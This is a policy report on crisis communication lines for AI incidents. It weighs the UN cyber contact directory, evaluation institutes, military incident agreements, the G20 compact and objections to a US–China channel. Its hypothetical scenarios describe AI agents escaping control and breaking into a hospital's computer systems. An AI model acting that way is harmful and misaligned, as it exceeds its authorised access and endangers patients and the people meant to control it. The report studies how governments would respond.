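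Small states worry about the workload. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, a July 2026 session on cyber security, Vanuatu's delegate said that the same handful of officials often have to run every channel the country joins. Australia asked governments not to overwhelm smaller countries with requests. If each of 119 other members of a global directory sent Vanuatu one routine notice a month, its officials would receive about four a day. Routine messages are a good way to keep a line between two large countries working, but in a directory they could be too much for a small country's staff.

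Governments also don't fully trust each other to use the directory honestly. Digital Watch reports that Germany and France raised the risk of misuse before the first exercise. Argentina's delegate said in July that successful test emails won't be enough unless states are confident enough to use the directory during an incident. Still, the directory has support from countries that agree on little else. The Dutch delegate saw its main value as connecting governments that previously had no clear line to each other, and Russia wants to improve it and hold cyber exercises under UN auspices, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

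### A network of technical institutes

The contact in Jakarta may know a lot about computer security but very little about AI agents. Government specialists in advanced AI already meet through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and Indonesia are not on the list.

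The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members renamed it at a meeting in San Diego to reflect a focus on the science of measurement, and Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By their 2026 meeting in Seoul, they had finished a first guide for outside evaluators, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs. The network's stated work does not include warning members about emergencies.

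That work could still make a crisis line more useful, because members that test models the same way will understand each other's warnings. The Canadian institute has also advised evaluators to be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding details that could help an attacker. Governments could sensibly follow the same rule in incident notices.

The Kimi K3 case shows the main weakness of the membership, since British evaluators could have called nine partners but none in the developer's home country. The institutes also depend on companies for access to models. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from AISI in 2026, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. If that model had escaped, British evaluators would have had few findings of their own to share.

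### An agreement among militaries

Neither the directory nor the institutes would help much with the stray drone in the South China Sea. If it were heading for a Philippine coastguard ship, American and Chinese officers could discuss it without anyone warning the crew.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security. States would adopt rules of the road for autonomous aircraft and ships. They could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas and arrange for their militaries to consult, with "potentially a hotline" for incidents as they happen.

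The rules would deal with how a machine behaves, because other navies can see that and can't see its software. A Philippine captain can tell that an American drone has come closer than the rules allow without knowing anything about its program, so a call about it could start from something both sides can observe. Horowitz and Scharre would prefer rules that a country harms itself by breaking. They give an opposite example from the First World War, when submarines could not follow the old rules on attacking ships without surfacing and exposing themselves, and the rules collapsed.

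Existing rules may not cover drones. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a CNAS workshop that tested these ideas on an imagined 2030 crisis around the Spratly Islands. Participants discussed a draft paper that examined the wording of existing agreements. The 2014 US–China rules on encounters at sea define a military vessel by reference to other documents, which seems to leave out uncrewed craft. An officer who called about a stray drone might first have to argue about whether the rules applied to it.

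Horowitz and Scharre leave the membership open. A follow-up study, CNAS (2024), describes the merits of two approaches. Starting with two powerful states might attract others by example, while starting with a group of like-minded states could create an "island" of agreed rules. For a hotline, starting with two rivals makes more sense, because like-minded states are the least likely to mistake each other's drones for an attack.

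The agreement remains a proposal. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* recommends it again and notes that sixty countries have endorsed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The declaration is a start on shared norms, but a captain also needs someone to call when a drone approaches.

### The G20 and the middle powers

By 2025, leaders' summits were paying little attention to AI emergencies. The G7 summit in Canada that June mostly left out the governance of the most advanced AI, as Shamir and Khullar (2025) complain in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November, leaders treated AI mainly as a tool for development, and the United States stayed away, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

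The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to change this when his country leads the G20 in 2027. In September 2026 he told the UN that he would seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for safe AI development, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles for each country to carry out, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

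On 30 November Burnham gave British MPs more detail about what he calls the Manchester Compact. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the compact's four safeguards: human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on how companies manage those risks, and benefits for the public.

That list includes no line between governments. If every G20 country required developers to report incidents, each government would have information to pass on, but it would still need to know whom to tell. Britain could add a list of contacts to the compact with very little effort.

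The timetable is slow for a compact meant to deal with emergencies. G20 leaders would agree on it in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, and Burnham himself has said the world can't wait that long to act, according to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord*. The Greek news site enikos.gr, relaying a Politico report, says British officials plan only private talks on his principles at the Miami summit in December 2026. A formal agreement on regulation would probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both.

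One person familiar with the British discussions described something like a coalition of the willing, and another said success would be a huge win for middle powers, countries with real influence but far less than the United States or China. Such a coalition could be useful even without the two largest AI powers. For example, once Australian officials understood the flaw in the Medicare portal, they could have told other members what to check in their own systems. But the coalition would have little power over the American and Chinese companies whose agents are most likely to cause trouble.

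In Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reports. The G20 had already moved toward this position in September, when all its members, including China and Britain, endorsed the American "Carolina Principles", according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. These non-binding guidelines favour separate rules for each sector and advise against new regulatory bodies for AI. Leaders are due to adopt them in Miami.

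A crisis line doesn't regulate anyone, so Trump could join one with twenty members without contradicting himself, just as he did when he agreed to one with Beijing. He could more easily refuse if the same document also set rules for developers, so Britain has a reason to negotiate the two separately.

| Proposal or body | Who takes part | Crisis line? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN contact directory | More than 120 states | Contacts for cyber incidents, whom the UN tests with a 24-hour deadline |
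| NAAIMES | Nine countries and the EU | No |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Nobody yet | Possibly, between militaries |
| Manchester Compact | The G20, if its members agree | No, though developers would report incidents |
| Carolina Principles | All G20 members | No |

### From two governments to twenty

Suppose twenty governments wanted to be able to reach each other about AI incidents. If every pair set up its own line, each government would need 19. Multiplying 20 by 19 counts every line twice, once from each end, so the total for n states is half the product:

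pairwise lines = n(n − 1) ÷ 2 = 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190

If a central office, or hub, receives and forwards messages, each government needs only one line to it, so 20 governments need only 20 lines. A twenty-first member would add 20 lines to the pairwise system but only one to the hub. If staff tested every line every two hours, each government would take part in 228 tests a day in the pairwise system, or about one every six minutes, compared with 12 a day with a hub.

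A hub is slower than a direct line because its staff have to handle each message. If the hub fails, all its members lose contact, whereas a broken bilateral line affects only two governments. The members would also have to agree on who runs it. They could encrypt their messages so that the hub's staff couldn't read them, but the staff would still see which governments were writing to each other and how often.

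A directory avoids most of these problems. One with 120 members has 120 entries to keep up to date and lets 7,140 pairs of governments contact each other directly. But most of those pairs will never have exchanged a message, so an officer who receives a first message will have no earlier ones from that government to judge it by.

A bilateral line also protects secrets better. A notice describing a software flaw is safer with one foreign government than with nineteen, any of which may employ hackers who want to exploit the flaw. During the UN talks, Malaysia raised the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels indicating how widely a recipient may share information. The labels help prevent careless sharing, but they don't stop a dishonest recipient from misusing the information.

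A line with more members reaches more governments, but more governments have to agree to it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the number of countries an agreement needs as one of the factors that determine whether it is feasible. If each government had an independent 95% chance of accepting a text, two governments would both accept it about 90% of the time, but twenty would all accept it only about 36% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because acceptance by Washington and Beijing would lead others to accept. Some designs also don't need every government to join. The UN directory opened with fewer than half of the UN's members.

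Most of the 190 pairs would also have little to tell each other about AI. Since American and Chinese companies build the most capable models, 37 lines would cover the most likely cases: one between Washington and Beijing, and one from each of them to each of the other 18 capitals. An official in Canberra or Jakarta could then question either government directly. If the dangerous system came from a laboratory in one of those 18 countries, as in Ruhl's example, its government would have to warn the other 17 through Washington or Beijing, or look them up in the UN directory.

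## The case that a line would be symbolic or harmful

Nineteen of those 37 lines would have one end in Beijing, where officials have often declined American calls in a crisis. That record is the main reason to suspect that the AI incident channel will be only symbolic. Some critics of crisis lines go further and argue that a line could do harm, because people would rely on it too much or Beijing would demand concessions in return.

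The named experts who have commented on the September agreement are mostly lukewarm. Su Lian Jye, chief analyst at the consultancy Omdia, called the dialogue a good start. He did not think it would remove all the differences over distillation (training one model on another's output), price competition and the pace of development, according to *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026), a report in the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, said the real questions were whether the text defines an incident and who sits at each end of the line. Kyle Chan, quoted in the same article, thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal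 was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

None of the four argues that a line would make things worse. The harsher arguments are about military links, and some were made years before the agreement, so they may not all hold for an AI incident.

### Calls that Beijing did and did not take

One argument against an AI line is that it would probably fail when it is most needed. A crisis line helps only if the other side takes the call, and in most known crises between the United States and China, Chinese leaders refused American calls or took them late. Freeman and McFarland, who document most of these crises, accept much of this argument. They advise Washington to stop treating crisis mechanisms with Beijing as a reliable way to prevent escalation, although they would keep negotiating them.

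| When | What had happened | What came of the American call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| April 2001 | An American EP-3 reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan | The Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
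| March 2009 | Chinese ships surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea | Nobody picked up; officials spoke about 24 hours later |
| Autumn 2020 | The PLA feared a surprise American attack | General Milley reached his counterpart and reassured him |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Milley could not reach their counterparts |
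| February 2023 | An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon | Defence Minister Wei Fenghe declined Austin's call |
| September 2024 | No acute crisis | Admiral Paparo and General Wu Yanan spoke, after months of delay |

The account of 2009 comes from Kristen Gunness, who was then advising the head of the US Navy and remembers that the phone "just rang". Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), an Associated Press report, quotes her and David Sedney, who negotiated the military link for the Pentagon. Sedney found that Chinese staff answered when Americans tested the line or called with holiday greetings. When the Americans raised anything more sensitive, the staff promised to call back once their leaders were ready to talk, but they never did.

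Accounts of 2001 differ. Freeman and McFarland describe the ambassador's 12-hour wait. Michael Green, who worked on Asia at President Bush's National Security Council, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that Bush himself tried 12 times to reach Jiang and failed. Both could be true, but since the number 12 appears in each, someone may have mixed up the two stories.

Accounts also differ on whether Beijing suspended the Defense Telephone Link in August 2022. Elmgren and Koh say that it never formally did, but made the link unusable in practice by cancelling the military talks around it. The events of February 2023 fit their version. Within hours of the balloon's destruction, Austin used the link to ask for a conversation. The Chinese Defence Ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue, and did not claim that the link was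 closed.

This list probably makes Beijing look somewhat worse than it is. American officials have good reason to publicise a refusal, while both governments have reason to keep quiet about a call that eased tensions. Even so, American officials met with silence or delay under four presidents, from Clinton to Biden, so one quarrel or one difficult minister can't explain the problem.

### Chinese reasons for not answering

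Freeman and McFarland write that Chinese leaders seem to see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders". The fear is that American pilots will fly closer to the Chinese coast if a phone call can smooth over a collision. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, which draws on Chinese-language journals, reports the same fear among Chinese defence scholars. Green thinks Beijing wants American commanders to be "anxious and nervous". Answering a hotline call could also look like accepting American patrols as normal, according to a commentary from RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore.

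Chinese officers also lack the authority to speak. Freeman and McFarland write that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. Even the defence minister may be the wrong person to reach. The Jamestown Foundation notes that Dong Jun, the minister in 2024, did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, so his job was mainly military diplomacy. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Christian Science Monitor that no one in the Chinese military wants to bring bad news to the top.

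A message may also have to pass through an intermediary in Beijing before it reaches the right military organisation. In an interview with Mishra (2024), in *China*, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment said that a telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the leaders' compound, reportedly receives defence hotline messages first and decides which military organisation should get them. If the staff there mistook a notice about an AI agent for a report of a routine computer fault, they could send it to the wrong place without anyone having decided to ignore it.

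Some Chinese writers defend silence as a tactic. Wang Xue of Nanjing University argues that China refuses and delays calls "to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure", and that this pressure helps prevent accidental escalation. Presumably a worried opponent is more careful. The RSIS commentary notes that the 2020 edition of the PLA's *Science of Military Strategy* suggests using an unavoidable crisis for political ends. An officer who follows that advice may think that talking early would give up an advantage.

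These reasons need different remedies. Standing permission to acknowledge and forward messages would solve the problem if staff lack the authority to respond, but not if their government has chosen not to respond.

The complaint about speeders is weaker for AI accidents than for patrols. Washington wants to fly reconnaissance missions, so Beijing may hope to discourage them by keeping the Pentagon nervous. But Washington doesn't want American AI agents to break into Chinese hospitals' computer systems, so leaving its calls unanswered would only discourage it from warning Beijing. The complaint still applies to autonomous drones near the Chinese coast, because a commander chooses where to send them.

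### Would Beijing answer if it were frightened?

Freeman and McFarland compare the call that worked in 2020, when Beijing feared an attack, with the one that failed in 2023 during the balloon incident, which caused a diplomatic row but apparently did not make China fear an attack. The Jamestown Foundation argues more generally that Beijing answers when it fears escalation, and that its silence means it sees no immediate threat. Zhao likewise told Mishra that China tends to prefer private, direct contact when it is genuinely worried. If they are right, Chinese leaders would take a call about AI in the most dangerous cases.

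That is the best reply to the record, but it depends heavily on the October 2020 case. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, China had just lost part of an embassy, a pilot and a balloon, respectively, in incidents involving American forces. The Chengdu hospital case is more like those than like October 2020. Chinese leaders would have reason to be both frightened and angry, and the record doesn't show which emotion would determine whether they took the call.

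It is also risky for an American officer to apply the Jamestown Foundation's rule in reverse, because he might take silence as a sign that Beijing is calm when its leaders are still arguing about how to retaliate.

Some of China's other hotlines are more encouraging. Indian and Chinese battalion and brigade commanders can talk immediately on at least six hotlines along their disputed border. The Jamestown Foundation says these are the only Chinese hotlines that work without a 48-hour response window. The two armies have clashed along that border several times, so good relations can't explain why these lines are faster. The officers know the local facts and can act on what they hear. By contrast, Beijing has left Philippine calls unanswered during disputes, and in 2016 it suspended a hotline with Taiwan after the island elected a president Beijing disliked.

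The closest precedent for an AI notice may be a link Zhao describes, on which an American military centre can warn its Chinese counterpart that two satellites are about to collide without going through the Foreign Ministry or an embassy. The recipient only has to check the orbits and perhaps move a satellite, and doesn't have to agree to a conversation or accept an American account of anyone's motives.

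An AI line has a better chance of working if the person who answers has to do little. In the 2022 and 2023 cases, American officials wanted a senior Chinese officer or minister to talk. In the Chengdu case, a duty officer could pass on a list of internet addresses to block while her leaders were still refusing to speak to Washington. Sedney's experience suggests that staff would pick up, but whether they could forward the list depends on the orders they had already received.

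Kevin Chen's RSIS commentary *A Crisis in Communication* (2023) argues that the two countries need a foundation of trust first and should keep the hotline for true emergencies. A call on a rarely used hotline does convey urgency. But if the two governments wait for trust before exchanging even technical notices, they give up one of the easier ways to build it.

### Is the September promise only a gesture?

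Freeman and McFarland see a pattern in which China suspends contacts after a crisis and later negotiates new ones. The US and Chinese militaries reached two agreements after a quarrel over Chinese hackers in 2014, and set up a working group on crisis communication after the bitter disputes of 2020. Beijing finds such negotiations useful for repairing relations, whether or not it intends to use the result. Two scholars at the PLA's National Defense University, Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie, wrote in 2017 that early proposals for such agreements had more to do with self-image and international opinion.

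On this view, the AI incident channel would have served its purpose as soon as the two presidents announced it. The same suspicion applies to American officials. Freeman and McFarland call Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's November 2025 announcement of new military channels a "longstanding ritual".

Zhao's account offers some evidence that the AI incident channel is more than symbolic. He says that Beijing tends to use bilateral channels for substance and multilateral meetings for publicity, and this channel is bilateral. But two presidents announced it during a state visit, which gave the promise a lot of publicity. Spending would be better evidence, because a government that only wants a gesture has no need to pay five or six people to monitor the channel at night.

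### What a message can prove

A hotline that carries only denials may do little to prevent misattribution, because a denial is informative only if an attacker would hesitate to send it. Fortune reports a Chinese version of this objection, that a hotline lets Americans talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. According to The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche, who supports an AI hotline, concedes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

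A hypothetical example shows when the objection is right. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that an intrusion from America was deliberate. Out of 100 such intrusions, he would expect 60 attacks and 40 accidents. Suppose also that the American government calls after 90% of the accidents, which makes 36 calls, and after 40% of the attacks, falsely claiming that they were accidents, which makes 24. A call then lowers the chance that the intrusion was an attack from 60% to 40%, because 24 of the 60 calls follow attacks.

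The call helps a good deal in this example because most attackers keep quiet. But attackers can learn to call. If a deceitful government calls after every attack, there are 60 false calls and still only 36 honest ones, so the chance that a call follows an attack is 60 out of 96, or 62.5%. The call now makes the analyst slightly more suspicious than he was before it, because deceitful governments always call, while honest ones sometimes miss their own accidents and don't.

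Evidence could still make the call believable. Suppose Washington can send working instructions for blocking the agent. Suppose also that honest callers can do this three times out of four, but only one attacker in ten is willing to, because it would stop the attack.

| What the analyst receives | Attacks | Accidents | Chance of an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers call 40% of the time: a call | 24 | 36 | 40% |
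| Attackers call 40% of the time: no call | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| Attackers always call: a call | 60 | 36 | 62.5% |
| Attackers always call: a call with working instructions | 6 | 27 | 18% |
| Attackers always call: a call without them | 54 | 9 | 86% |

If a strong signal makes a government look innocent, its absence makes even an innocent government look more guilty. An honest government whose company has lost its logs would fall into the last row, and one that hadn't yet noticed the accident would fall into the second. A line also can't make Beijing more trusting on average. In the first two rows, 60 cases end at 40% and 40 end at 90%, so the average is still 60%. The line helps the analyst tell accidents from attacks, which is useful only if there are some of each.

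Instructions for blocking an agent are convincing only while the agent is still inside the hospital's systems, because a spy who has already copied the files he wanted loses nothing by helping to block further access. Once the intrusion is over, Washington would need other evidence that an attacker would find hard to produce, such as company records of a test that went wrong, with times and addresses the hospital could compare with its own, or proof that the same agent had also broken into American systems. The analyst would still have to consider that this evidence might be forged.

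### Relying on a line that fails

James Fanell, a retired navy captain and former intelligence director for the US Pacific Fleet, worries that a line could make the American military careless. He told The Washington Times (2020) that China "may try and make us dependent upon such a protocol" and then not answer in a crisis. He reasons that people take more risks when they believe they have a way out, so if it fails, they are in more danger than if they had never had it.

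The Chinese complaint about speeders has the same structure, though Beijing blames the driver and Fanell blames whoever made the seatbelt. A little arithmetic covers both:

danger with a line ÷ danger without it = growth in risky activity × (1 − share of crises the line defuses)

Suppose a navy sends out 50 percent more autonomous drones because it has a hotline. The hotline must then defuse a third of the resulting crises to bring the danger back to where it was. If Beijing answers half the calls, and half the answered calls work, the hotline defuses only a quarter of the crises. The danger is then 1.5 × 0.75, or about 1.13 times what it was, so the navy would have been safer without the hotline. Without the extra drones, the same hotline would have cut the danger by a quarter.

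An unreliable line harms only people who act as if it were reliable. Freeman and McFarland's low expectations are a good remedy. Commanders can plan every deployment on the assumption that nobody in Beijing will pick up, and drills can include an unanswered call. This is easier to order than to enforce, because no record shows how much an officer's confidence depended on the line.

A related fear is that leaders may treat a line as a substitute for making AI systems safer, because their time is limited and a line takes less effort than a law and is much easier to announce at a summit. By the same formula, if governments relax their standards and twice as many agents escape, the line has to defuse half the incidents to offset the increase.

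The evidence so far is ambiguous on whether the channel is a substitute for safety rules. The Straits Times reported that Trump agreed to the alert system in September while saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. But nothing suggests that he would have wanted more guardrails without the channel, and the White House Accord, which calls for internal controls at companies, followed within days. An official citing the channel as a reason to drop a safety rule would be much better evidence of substitution.

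Ruhl answers this objection by treating a hotline as one of several layers of defence. He accepts that many measures should concentrate on prevention, but wants a way to respond when prevention fails. That is a good reason to have both, though politicians may not pay for both.

### What Beijing might ask in return

If Washington wants a line more than Beijing does, Beijing can demand concessions for joining, staying, or answering calls. Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, told senators in 2023 that China opened and shut communication channels to show whether it was pleased with the United States.

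Elmgren and Koh reply that roughly equal fear on both sides protects the channel, because closing it would then hurt Beijing as much as Washington. As evidence that Chinese fear is growing, they note that Xi has repeatedly called for systems to monitor the technology and respond to emergencies, and recently singled out "technological loss of control".

The reply is more convincing about setting up a line than about using one. Beijing promised the channel in September without getting the chip controls lifted, but it could still set a condition for taking a call. In 2023 the condition was the "proper atmosphere", and after an attack on a Chinese hospital it might be a public apology. Even if both countries are equally afraid, a leader who expects the other to give way first may threaten to close the line, although closing it would hurt both.

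MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid such bargaining by refusing to trade at all. They say Washington should not even consider letting China have more powerful chips in return for restraint on its open-source models. A firm refusal removes much of the incentive to ask, but American officials have to be willing to lose the line, which is easier if they have never depended on it.

Quarrels over rank are a lesser form of the same problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) found it perplexing that military talks had stalled while Chinese media complained that Austin had not asked to meet Wei, the defence minister. The two governments had just settled a protocol dispute before a meeting of diplomats in Tianjin, so they could resolve such disputes when they wanted to. If an agreement names the offices at each end, nobody needs to argue about rank during an emergency, though a government that wants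 an excuse not to talk will probably find another.

### Leaks and slow calls

A useful notice has to tell the other government something it doesn't know, and a rival may use that information to attack or catch up. Even a notice that leaves out how the model works reveals that an incident happened, and some governments mind that more than others. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, whom Freeman and McFarland quote, says that Beijing prefers to maintain "a high level of secrecy" in nuclear matters.

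Software can also act faster than people can make a phone call. A line between duty officers could not stop the machine-speed escalation that Tom's Hardware describes, and the 48 hours that the Defense Telephone Link allows for a response would be far too long. But some incidents move more slowly. The attack on Hugging Face went on for days, which left time for many calls if anyone had known whom to contact. A government may also take hours to decide whether to retaliate, so a message could still arrive before its leaders decide.

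### What better design can fix

One way to rank the objections is by how much a well-designed line could do to address them, with the most fixable first.

| Objection | What design can do | What it can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls leak secrets | Limit notices to behaviour and ways to block it | Hide that an incident happened |
| A message proves little | Send evidence that an attacker would not want to give | Help when the evidence is missing or the attack is over |
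| People are too slow | Let duty officers send and forward notices without approval | Stop an exchange that ends in seconds |
| A line breeds false security | Practise with calls that nobody answers | Control how safe a commander feels |
| Beijing will demand concessions | Name the offices and attach no rewards | Make Beijing want the line as much as Washington does |
| Beijing will not answer | Ask only for a receipt and a forwarded notice | Make leaders talk when they have decided not to |
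| A line replaces prevention | Very little | Pass laws or pay for safety testing |

The order of the middle objections is debatable. Someone who expects most AI crises to unfold in seconds would move the objection that a hotline is too slow to the bottom, and someone who trusts military planners would move the objection about false security up.

The first three problems are largely procedural, and specialists from both countries could work on them before the next summit. The last three depend mainly on what leaders want. A better form would not have persuaded Wei Fenghe to take Austin's call in 2023, because he, or someone above him, had decided that the Americans should wait.
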